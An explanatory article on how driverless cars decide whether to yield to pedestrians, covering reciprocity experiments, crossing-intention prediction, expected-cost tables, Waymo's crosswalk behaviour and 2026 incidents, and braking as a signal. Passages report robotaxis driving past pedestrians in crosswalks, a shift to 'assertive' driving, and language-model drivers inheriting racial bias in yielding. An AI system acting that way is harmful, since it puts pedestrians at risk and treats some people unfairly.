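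Without messages, players took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. When they could send "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", they did so in 24.7%. Exchanging messages was linked particularly to whether the player who had gone first gave way in the next round. Because players could send both messages, the experiment can't isolate the effect of thanks. It also had only 15 pairs in each condition, and the players knew they would meet again, unlike most drivers and pedestrians.

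Automatic braking and automatic swerving had opposite effects on turn-taking. When the cars braked automatically before a collision, players with messages took turns in 32.0% of rounds. When the cars swerved automatically, nobody took turns, with or without messages. A player who cannot crash head-on does at least as well by driving straight ahead as by swerving, provided the automatic swerve is no worse for them than a voluntary one. In a separate test, pairs who had played five rounds with automatic steering did not start giving way noticeably more after it was switched off.

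Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with 120 new pairs in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*. They found more reciprocity between people who drove physical robots than between people who drove virtual cars, and automatic steering again suppressed it. Simulator studies may therefore underestimate how readily people return a favour on a real street. The results also suggest that people have less reason to take turns with a machine that will always get out of the way, which is relevant to whether they take advantage of cautious cars.

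### Favours passed on to strangers

Most people on a city street will not meet again, so any benefit a driver gets from yielding has to come from someone other than the pedestrian he yields to. That pedestrian may go on to help someone else, which economists call upstream indirect reciprocity. People may also treat the driver better because they know he has helped others, giving him a reputation benefit.

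There is good evidence that drivers pass favours on. In *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt ran an experiment with 316 drivers in a large shopping-centre car park in Brisbane. One experimenter waited in a side lane to be let out. Among drivers who had not received a favour, 14.6% stopped, compared with 32.1% of those whom a second experimenter had just stopped to let out of another side lane.

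The effect was about as strong among drivers who had passed three or more lanes since the favour as among those who had come from the next lane along. This suggests that drivers weren't stopping just because they had recently pulled out and were still going slowly. Traffic made a larger difference than the favour did. On a clear road, the favour raised the stopping rate from 4% to 20%. When cars were queuing at the exit and stopping barely delayed drivers, it raised the rate from 56% to 81%.

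Reputation seems to have played little part. Drivers with a passenger to impress were no more likely to stop than drivers who were alone, and the waiting experimenter could not know what kind of person was coming. Mujcic and Leibbrandt think gratitude is a plausible cause, but they cannot rule out that seeing one person stop simply reminds drivers that stopping is normal there. Everyone in the experiment was in a car, so it did not test whether a pedestrian who has been let across drives more generously afterwards.

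A fleet of robotaxis could still build a reputation in a way that a private driver cannot. The cars look alike and run similar software, so a pedestrian can apply what she learned from one of them to the next. If they yield reliably, she may start crossing sooner, and the company's cars will spend less time waiting. But other people who learn that the cars yield can also conclude that it is safe to cut in front of them.

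### When there is nobody to thank

A driverless car does not yield more because someone waved at it, unless engineers have programmed it to. Otherwise, pedestrians can give back only the time the car saves when they cross promptly and their opinion of it.

Hauber, Preis and Engeln, in *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles’ Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*, studied these opinions in San Francisco through 13 field observations and 28 interviews. All the cyclists and 77% of the pedestrians wanted driverless cars to prioritise defensive, considerate behaviour, compared with 42% of the drivers. The cars did behave defensively towards pedestrians and cyclists, which may help explain why people there spoke well of them. But interviewees repeatedly complained that the cars communicated too little, which made them seem less considerate. Some drivers admitted cutting in front of cautious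 cars, and Hauber and colleagues call the result a "reciprocity gap". The percentages could easily shift with more interviews, but one would expect pedestrians to favour defensive behaviour more than drivers do, because pedestrians benefit when a car stops.

Some designers hope to close the gap by making the car more likeable. In *Please, Go Ahead! Fostering Prosocial Driving with Sympathy-Eliciting Automated Vehicle External Displays*, Sahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues propose displays that imitate informal human cues, so that drivers will feel for an automated car and let it in. Research outside traffic gives the idea some support. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people in Japan and the United States generally cooperated less with machines than with humans. The difference disappeared when the machine's virtual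 face showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated. When it showed joy after exploiting someone, people were as biased against it as before.

A car at a crossing has no face and only a second or two to interact with a pedestrian, so the result may not carry over. Research on the subject is also at an early stage. In a 2021 workshop proposal, Şahin, Müller and colleagues wrote that there were no systematic methods for studying considerate behaviour between automated vehicles and other road users. A display that makes people like the car could also mislead them about whether it has detected them, so designers should measure when people step out as well as how they rate the car.

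### Courtesy decided in advance

Somebody decides months in advance whether a driverless car will yield, whereas a human driver decides in a hurry, with the pedestrian in front of him. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) asked whether deciding in advance makes people more or less selfish. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), Gratch had expected people to be more selfish, because earlier work suggested that they care less about others when an intermediary acts for them.

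In the researchers' first experiment, as Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes it, 96 Americans each played a game with three other players. Every time their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy for everyone's benefit. Half chose on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand, ten times each. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish they had rated themselves.

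Later experiments brought the total to 1,225 volunteers. In these, the effect persisted when people could change their minds along the way, and it did not depend on whether the other players cooperated. It also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars. The researchers explain that a small immediate reward is less tempting when people plan ahead. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* likewise found that groups cooperated more when artificial agents played on their members' behalf, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents.

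The air conditioning game is very different from a zebra crossing. Everyone in the game shared the benefit of restraint, whereas a passenger whose car yields gives up time for a stranger outside it. De Melo also points out that governments and manufacturers will influence how real cars behave, and that people want other people's cars to save as many lives as possible but their own to protect the driver.

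A Chinese experiment, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found that participants cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance. When they could change decisions the system had already made, they cooperated more if those initial decisions were more cooperative. If people treated a yielding setting the same way, the manufacturer's default would largely determine how readily their cars yielded.

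## Deciding whether to stop for someone at the kerb

A car travelling at 40 km/h needs 31 metres to stop gently. At that distance, it is often unclear whether a woman at the kerb wants to cross, is waiting for a friend or is reading her phone. The software has to detect her, estimate the chance that she wants to cross, apply the law, compare the consequences of stopping and driving on, and decide while there is still room to brake.

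Human drivers face the same doubt. In October 2025, Ibaraki Prefecture in Japan surveyed 1,000 residents online about crossings without traffic lights. Of the 487 drivers who did not always stop for someone near a crossing, 34.3% said the main reason was that they couldn't tell whether the person would cross. Another 21.6% feared that a car behind would hit or overtake them, and only 5.1% said stopping was too much trouble. The respondents came from a commercial panel, and they may have been more willing to admit to doubt than to laziness. But some pedestrians do leave drivers unsure, since 21.7% of all respondents said they cross without doing anything in particular to show their intention.

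### Estimating what the person wants

According to Waymo's *Pedestrian Safety Month*, the company's system starts by recognising pedestrians, cyclists, cars and objects, then uses what it has learned from testing and experience to predict what they might do next.

Recognition is hardest when the view is poor. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) lists hidden pedestrians and lighting among the main factors that affect prediction. *NightSteps* (2026), which introduces a dataset of night scenes only, found that low light can make pedestrian detection inaccurate. People also predicted crossings in these scenes better than the general-purpose models Gemini and ChatGPT did. Robotaxis may do better, because they use more specialised software and many carry lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark.

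Once the software has found the woman, it can use her position, heading, gaze and movement to estimate whether she will cross. Someone at the edge of the kerb who faces the road and leans forward is more likely to cross than someone a metre back who faces along the pavement. Each cue changes the odds, but none is conclusive. Suppose that people who are about to cross look towards an approaching car four times as often as people who are not. Beside a bus stop where one in 20 people at the kerb crosses, the odds before she looks are 1 to 19. If she looks, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a 17% chance. At a zebra crossing where half the people at the kerb cross, the same look raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

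Developers usually train such predictors on video in which people have labelled each pedestrian's behaviour. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes the two most popular collections, JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Europe, and one version is skewed towards people who are crossing or about to cross. PIE has almost ten times as many frames, but they all come from Toronto in clear weather. A model trained mostly on people who cross will tend to overestimate the chance of crossing on streets where few people do. Braking decisions depend on accurate probabilities, so events forecast at 10% should happen about one time in ten. High accuracy on yes-or-no predictions does not guarantee this.

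The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the PIE dataset distinguishes the intention to cross from the act of crossing. A woman may want to cross but stay on the kerb because no driver stops. If developers trained a model only on whether people crossed, it could learn from streets with inconsiderate drivers that people at the kerb rarely cross, and the car could then drive past them too.

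### What the law requires and what a mistake costs

A car doesn't need to predict whether a pedestrian will step out when the law already requires it to yield, as it does in California when someone is crossing within a crosswalk. The type of crossing also affects the prediction. People do step out at crosswalks but behave differently on other stretches of road, according to Brad Ideas' *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars*.

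Where the law leaves a choice, the software can compare the car's options by giving each possible outcome a penalty. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the woman, travelling at 40 km/h, and the software estimates a 10% chance that she will step out. The car can keep its speed, slow to 30 km/h until it has passed her, or brake to a stop. The next table gives the penalty for each outcome in seconds. The probability and penalties are invented, though the delays are roughly what gentle braking and acceleration at 2 m/s² would produce.

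| The car's choice | Cost if she steps out | Cost if she stays | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 40 km/h | 30 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| Ease down to 30 km/h | 8 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Brake to a stop | 6 s | 10 s | 9.6 s |

The 30 seconds are mostly a penalty for the hard braking, the risk that the car behind runs into the robotaxi and the risk of hitting the pedestrian. Stopping for someone who stays on the kerb delays the car by 10 seconds. It loses 5.6 seconds by slowing down and speeding up again, and spends the other 4.4 waiting to see what the pedestrian does.

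Easing off has the lowest expected penalty, 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 2.0 seconds, even though she stays on the kerb nine times out of ten. If *p* is the chance that she steps out, easing off beats keeping speed when 8*p* + 1.3(1 − *p*) is less than 30*p*, which holds when *p* is above 5.6%. Braking to a stop becomes the best choice only when *p* is above about 81%.

Slowing slightly adds little delay and makes a late reaction much less dangerous. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is 20 metres away, the car must brake at 3.1 m/s² from 40 km/h but only 1.7 m/s² from 30 km/h. Near a school, a designer might treat being surprised by a pedestrian as equivalent to 120 seconds of delay instead of 30, and the car should then slow even if the chance of someone stepping out is just over 1%.

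The table leaves out the time the woman loses if she wants to cross and the car drives past, which would favour stopping. It also trades the risk of injuring someone against delay. A designer who rejects that trade-off can require that the car always be able to stop for anyone it can see at the kerb, and compare only the speeds that allow this.

### Why waiting for certainty fails

The woman's behaviour depends on the car's, so she may be waiting for it to slow while the software waits for her to move. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of turning vehicles, nine of them automated. In several of those nine, the pedestrian began to slow as the car entered the intersection and kept slowing although the car made no sudden movement. The paper suggests that pedestrians may have taken the car's smooth, steady speed as a refusal to yield.

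*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that when someone had to avoid a crash, the pedestrian yielded in 46% of encounters with automated cars and 37% of those with human-driven cars. It attributes the difference to greater caution around unfamiliar vehicles. Speed mattered more. When the pedestrian was moving fast and the vehicle slowly, the vehicle yielded 97% of the time. When an automated car was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly, the pedestrian yielded 74% of the time.

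If the software takes a pedestrian's hesitation as a sign that she doesn't want to cross, the car will drive on and she will stay at the kerb, so the prediction will appear correct even if she wanted to cross. Slowing slightly while the car is still far away gives her a reason to show what she wants. If she steps forward, the car can continue slowing to a gentle stop, and if she doesn't, it has lost about a second.

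### Fowler's crosswalk test

In December 2024, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler wrote about a marked crosswalk he uses in San Francisco. In his video, he took one step from the kerb and waited to see whether Waymo's robotaxis would stop for him. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he tried this more than 20 times and the cars stopped about 30% of the time. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports more than a dozen failures, which is consistent with that rate (14 failures in 20 attempts). Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* adds that the road had a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h), that cars also passed Fowler when he was stuck on a small median, and that many human drivers seemed to drive through as well.

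Waymo replied that its cars account for signs of a pedestrian's intent, including forward motion, and for the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the vehicles beside it weren't yielding. Slashdot reports that the company would not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement in how it interacts with pedestrians."

Fowler stopped after one step, which removed the forward motion that Waymo's software looks for. Careful pedestrians do the same, because they don't want to walk in front of a car until they know it will stop. Fowler found that he could make a car stop by darting into the street, but this is dangerous for anyone and impossible for many older people. His other attempts, such as crossing with a second person or sticking one foot out, worked only sometimes.

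The test is a limited measure of Waymo's judgement. At 35 mph, a gentle stop takes about 61 metres, so a car closer than that when Fowler stepped down would have had to brake harder. The overall count does not separate those cars from ones that had plenty of room. The count also comes from one man at one crosswalk, and among the friends he quotes, some find the cars too careful on quiet streets while others find them too aggressive around schools. Still, Fowler was standing in the roadway, where the case for a legal duty to yield is much stronger than for someone on the kerb.

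Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously for people standing in a marked crosswalk, because this might encourage other drivers to stop too. Fowler's article also mentioned a federal investigation into unexpected driving behaviour by Waymo's cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed it in July 2025 without further action, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The investigation began with 22 reports, including 17 of collisions, and did not settle whether the cars should have stopped for Fowler.

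### Waymo's move to assertive driving

A year after Fowler's test, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

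One pedestrian told Bindley that while he was in a crosswalk, a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. He was startled and guessed, correctly, that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. He said the cars follow the rules of the road but have to make trade-offs when rules conflict, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

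A car stuck behind a delivery truck has to break one rule or another, which is a good reason for flexibility. That reason hardly applies to pedestrians, because waiting for someone to walk clear breaks no rule and delays the car by only a second.

### The incidents of 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

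Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. In *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymos, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have injured her more severely.

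Waymo's comparison puts a human driver in the same situation, so it doesn't address whether 17 mph was already too fast. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. A crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were also in the area. NHTSA later asked Waymo, among other things, how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children.

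By a rough calculation, the Waymo would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked at the same point. That was the speed limit in a school zone that had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The same braking over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so braking that cuts 17 mph to 6 would stop a car that started at √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. The software could not have predicted the girl's intention before she was visible, but it could have estimated the chance that some child would run out from between the cars.

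*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell in plain view while crossing with her father in San Francisco's Noe Valley in late August, just as a Waymo began to move off from a nearby stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believed the car could easily have killed her. Waymo said its sensors had detected both of them and the car had already stopped before he stepped in.

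Both accounts could be largely true, since the father did not wait to find out whether the car would stop. He also said that the car had displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but this evidently did not reassure him while the car was moving towards his daughter. Waymo said that the car had operated safely and that the company was still working on how its vehicles communicate their movements. The dispute would not have arisen if the car had stayed at the stop sign until the two were across.

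Beyond these individual cases, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents of many kinds, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that Waymo's own research found 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers, but crash figures do not include cars that drive past someone waiting to cross.

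Not every crash involving a Waymo and a pedestrian shows a failure to yield. In Los Angeles in July, Waymo said, another car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Dallas in August, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

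### When stopping causes a crash

On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo in Denver stopped at an intersection without a marked crosswalk or a stop sign. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that a driver hit the car that had stopped behind it, pushing that car into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting in the curb cut, the ramp from the pavement to the road, and then crossed safely. The two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one said they had seen nobody crossing.

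Police cited the driver who caused the collision for following too closely. Colorado law requires drivers to yield at unmarked crossings too, so the Waymo's stop appears to have been lawful. But drivers who do not expect a car to stop there are less ready to brake, and designers have to take the resulting crashes into account, whoever is at fault.

Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react. Suppose a driver is following one second behind a robotaxi at 40 km/h and glances away, so he starts braking two seconds after the robotaxi does. If the robotaxi brakes at 2 m/s², he can still stop in time by braking at a little over 3 m/s². If it brakes at 6 m/s², he hits it before he starts braking.

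Google had a similar crash in August 2016, when Waymo was still its self-driving car project. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) describes how a test car began to brake for a pedestrian on a six-lane road in Mountain View, California. The test driver took over and braked firmly, and a car that was changing lanes hit the test car from behind. Engineers replayed the incident in software and found that, without the driver's intervention, the test car would have braked slightly less hard and stopped a little closer to the crosswalk. They could not tell whether that would have prevented the collision.

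Crashes still happen when robotaxis slow for people. Two June 2026 crash reports to NHTSA (2026) describe examples involving Waymo vehicles. In San Francisco, a Waymo was slowing for pedestrians crossing against the light when it collided with a heavy truck approaching from behind. In Beverly Hills, another was slowing for a pedestrian standing in its lane when it collided with an SUV from the next lane. The Beverly Hills report lists no injuries.

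On a road with several lanes in the same direction, stopping can also endanger the pedestrian. She may see the nearest car stop, assume she can cross, and walk into the path of a car in the next lane. The stopped car hides her and that car's driver from each other. A human driver who waves her across makes this worse, and an external signal could too if she takes it to mean that the whole road is clear.

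Where a robotaxi stops for a pedestrian affects how soon a driver in the next lane can see her. Suppose it stops 2.5 metres short of her path, and a second car in the next lane is 20 metres from her path, travelling at 40 km/h. With ordinary lane and car widths, its driver can see her only when she is about 1.2 metres from his lane, less than a second before she walks into it. If he takes one second to react, he then has to brake at nearly 7 m/s² to stop before her path. If the robotaxi had stopped 10 metres short, he could have seen her all the way across the robotaxi's lane.

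Waymo's explanation to Fowler, that a car may not stop if the cars beside it aren't yielding, is therefore partly a safety argument. However, if every driver reasons this way, nobody stops first. The car can instead slow early, stop well back from the crossing and watch the next lane. This gives the pedestrian a better view of approaching traffic, though it cannot make the other drivers stop.

### The letter of the law or local practice

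The case for following the letter of the law is that a person in the crosswalk does not have to prove that she wants to cross. A child who hesitates or a blind person listening for traffic has the same right of way as a confident adult, but gives the software weaker evidence of intent. A fixed rule is also easier for pedestrians to learn and for regulators to check. In California, police can now issue notices to the companies that operate driverless cars. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026) requires manufacturers to pass them on within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for notices marked for priority review, and a company that doesn't may lose its permit.

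Software that copies human drivers also copies their choices about whom to stop for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield. It tests language models in the role of driver and reports that they can pick up such biases. Even if a company removed race from its software's inputs, the software could still reproduce the difference through clothing or neighbourhood.

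People who defend following local practice can cite Denver. Other drivers plan around what cars usually do, so a car that stops where others don't can surprise them, even when it is right to stop. The law also leaves much unsettled, such as what a driver owes someone who is still on the kerb. In the Ibaraki survey, 17.2% of the drivers who did not always stop said their main reason was that no car was behind them and the pedestrian could cross more safely after their own car had passed. That is sometimes true, but drivers also have a motive to believe it, because it gives them a reason not to stop.

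The case for following local driving practice is stronger when a pedestrian is on the kerb than when she is already in the crosswalk. While she is on the kerb, a car can reasonably use its forecast of what she will do, and what local drivers expect, to decide how early to slow and whether to do more than the law requires. Once she has stepped into the crosswalk and the car has room to stop safely, a forecast that she will wait is a poor reason to drive on, because she may be waiting only to see whether the car will obey the law.

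## Showing the decision through braking and speed

After a driverless car's software decides to stop for a pedestrian, the pedestrian still has to recognise that the car is stopping, mostly from how it moves. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants rated a vehicle's yielding, speed and distance as more important to their crossing decisions than any explicit cue. A stop can look very different from the kerb depending on how the car brakes.

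| What the car can vary | What a pedestrian may take from it |
|---|---|
| When it starts braking | Early braking suggests that it has detected her and will stop |
| How hard it brakes | Hard braking is easier to see, but alarming if it comes late |
| How far short of her path it stops | A wide space suggests that it is leaving her room |
| Its position in the lane | Moving towards her side suggests stopping, moving away suggests passing |
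| How far its nose dips | A dip confirms that it is braking |
| How soon it creeps forward | Creeping suggests that it is about to go |

### Two stops from 40 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and has to stop at a line a few metres short of a pedestrian's path. It can start braking at 1.5 m/s² when it is 41 metres from the line, or keep its speed until it is 15 metres away and then brake at 4 m/s².

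| | Early stop, 1.5 m/s² | Late stop, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the line when braking begins | 41 m | 15 m |
| Time from the start of braking to standstill | 7.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Time from the 41-metre point to standstill | 7.4 s | 5.1 s |
| Speed 15 m from the line | 24 km/h | 40 km/h |

The early stop takes 2.3 seconds longer, and the woman sees the car begin to slow 2.3 seconds sooner. These two times are equal at any speed. A car that brakes steadily from speed *v* over a distance *d* takes 2*d*/*v* to stop, so a car that starts braking at distance *d*₁ takes 2*d*₁/*v*. If it waits until *d*₂ to brake, it travels at full speed for (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/*v* and then takes 2*d*₂/*v* to stop. The early stop therefore takes (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/*v* longer, which is also how much sooner the car begins to slow.

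However, the car loses those 2.3 seconds by stopping early only if she waits for it to stop in both cases. Suppose she takes 2.7 seconds to cross the lane and the car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If she waits, the car loses a total of 10.1 seconds with the early stop and 7.8 with the late one. If early braking leads her to set off after three seconds, she clears the lane while the car is still rolling at 9 km/h, and it loses only 4.4 seconds. Early braking saves time over a late stop that she would have waited for, as long as she starts before the car has slowed to about 12 km/h.

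A pedestrian's choice depends partly on how the car brakes, and *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) builds that influence into the car's software. The paper criticises planners that assume the pedestrian will simply choose the best way to resolve the encounter.

### What pedestrians notice about braking

*Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) compared early and late braking in the Leeds simulator. Thirty people aged 20 to 67 stood beside a single lane while a car with no driver approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting three or six seconds away. The car either braked steadily from the start, held its speed before braking harder, or did not brake. At 40 km/h and six seconds away, for example, it braked at 0.96 m/s²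 immediately or at 2.34 m/s² after 3.4 seconds. When it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres from the participant.

Everyone crossed when the car yielded. Again, braking made little difference to people who set off while the car was still far away. Those still on the kerb tended to wait for a complete stop when the car braked late, but more of them set off before it stopped when it braked early. The car's distance when they set off differed by only about 0.8 metres on average between early and late braking, but a car braking at 1 m/s² takes 1.3 seconds to cover its last 0.8 metres.

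A car that brakes early takes longer to stop, so pedestrians who start crossing before it has stopped do not necessarily start sooner than they would if it braked late. This may be why *Automated vehicles in urban traffic* (2020), a virtual-reality experiment with six ways of approaching, could not establish whether early braking saved time, although it found that pedestrians tended to prefer it.

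In the Leeds experiment, the late braking was also harder, so the results don't show whether people disliked its lateness or its force. In *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal*, Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues (2019) tested how quickly people detected braking in videos. People detected it faster when the car braked harder and when it was travelling more slowly. This suggests that lateness is the problem, since harder braking is easier to see. Even so, Ackermann and colleagues recommend smooth, early braking.

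Pedestrians can fail to notice gentle braking that begins far away. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021) describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which most people recognised that a nearby car was braking from 15 km/h, but not that a more distant one was braking from 40 km/h. Some people miss even much stronger braking. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), an online video experiment, 29 participants had noticed no change in the vehicles' movement or were unsure about it, although some of the vehicles had slowed from 30 km/h to 2 km/h. People were also less willing to cross in front of an automated bus than in front of a small automated car, so a bus may have to wait longer for pedestrians even if it brakes in the same way.

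A car can make early braking easier to see by braking firmly at first and then easing off. Sripada and colleagues summarise an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues that compared constant braking with hard, early braking ("defensive") and hard, late braking ("aggressive"). Pedestrians started crossing sooner with the defensive pattern. Braking at 3 m/s² for 1.5 seconds slows a car from 40 km/h to 24 km/h, compared with 32 km/h if it brakes at 1.5 m/s². But if the car starts braking 41 metres from the line, the firmer braking leaves it 28 metres to cover while slowing, so it takes about ten seconds to stop, compared with 7.4 seconds at a steady 1.5 m/s². The pattern therefore saves time only if pedestrians respond to the initial firm braking.

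Dietrich and colleagues also altered how the car's nose dips when it brakes. They removed the dip, exaggerated it or made it happen before the car braked, and participants generally disliked all three changes. Participants expected the dip to match how hard the car was slowing, so designers have little reason to alter the suspension.

### How far short to stop

Where the car will stop affects what the woman sees well before it gets there. At distance *D* and speed *v*, the car's apparent time to arrival is *D*/*v*, which falls by one second every second if the car does not brake. If it brakes at *a*, the apparent time changes at a rate of −1 + *aD*/*v*². To stop exactly at her path, the car must brake at *v*²/(2*D*), which makes the rate −0.5. Tian and colleagues explain that a rate above −0.5 means the car is braking hard enough to stop before it reaches her.

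A car that will stop farther from a pedestrian's path has to brake harder from the same distance and speed, so its apparent time to arrival (its distance from her path divided by its current speed) falls more slowly. With steady braking, a car 20 metres from her path that will stop 2.5 metres short has an apparent time that is still falling by 0.43 seconds every second. If it will stop 10 metres short, the apparent time has already stopped falling. This always happens when the car is twice as far from her path as the place where it will stop, so stopping farther back shows her sooner that the time gap is no longer closing.

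Pedestrians respond as this calculation suggests. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* cites research in which pedestrians took drivers' exaggerated braking and "short-stopping" as cues to cross, and crossed more readily when the car stopped farther from the crosswalk. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) shows the same pattern in human data and reproduces it with simulated pedestrians. However, the car that stopped farther away in that comparison also started braking earlier, so either difference could have encouraged people to cross.

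A car can also stop too far back. If it is standing 25 metres from a crossing, it might be letting out a passenger or waiting for a parking space, and the pedestrian has no particular reason to think it has stopped for her. The cars in these experiments stopped much closer, at 2.5 metres in Leeds and 8.5 metres in Sripada and colleagues' videos, so the results don't show how far is too far. Until someone tests this, stopping roughly five to ten metres short seems reasonable, and it also gives drivers in the next lane a better view of the pedestrian.

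### Early and late braking with a real car

Most of this evidence comes from simulators and videos, but *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) tested a real self-driving car, with a backup driver at the wheel, at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus. The car approached at 30 km/h and began braking either 40 metres before its stopping point, at 0.86 m/s², or 20 metres before it, at 1.73 m/s². In half of these tests, a light strip on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake.

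The 32 participants took turns as pedestrian and passenger. As pedestrians, they stood with their backs to the crosswalk until a staff member asked them to turn round and walk towards it. On the first run, the car drove through without stopping so they would not assume it always yielded.

When the car braked from 40 metres, pedestrians entered its lane while it was farther away, with or without the light. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the pedestrians decided to cross earlier. That is plausible, but a car that brakes early is farther from the crosswalk at every moment of the approach, so the distances would differ somewhat even if people set off at the same time.

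Without the light, 22 of the 32 pedestrians gave above-midpoint ratings of their confidence that the car would yield when it braked early, and 15 did when it braked late, a difference that was not statistically significant. The light raised confidence with both kinds of braking, but people crossed earlier with it only when the car also braked early. Passengers were also more confident with early braking, so their preferences did not conflict with those of pedestrians.

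Designers can learn little about hard braking from the experiment. Even its "aggressive" stop was gentler than the 2 m/s² that counts as gentle braking in the earlier calculations, because the researchers were protecting people who really walked in front of the car. The experiment also included only adults and took place in sunny weather with no other traffic.

### Lane position and cars that will not stop

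A car can also show its decision by moving sideways within its lane. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animated videos of a car approaching at about 40 km/h and asked them to hold down a key while they felt safe to cross. In some videos the car moved 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres to one side. When the car was yielding, more people held the key if it moved towards them, and the effect grew with the size of the movement. Participants also found this more intuitive than a yielding car that moved away.

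Few people on a street would understand the signal. Even after 56 videos and repeated questions about whether the car's behaviour was intuitive, only about 34% of participants correctly explained why it had moved sideways, and 10% thought it had a technical or driver problem. In a pilot study without those repeated questions, only 7% understood the movement. The lane in the videos was also 5 metres wide, whereas in a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres on each side, and moving towards the kerb could put it in the way of a cyclist.

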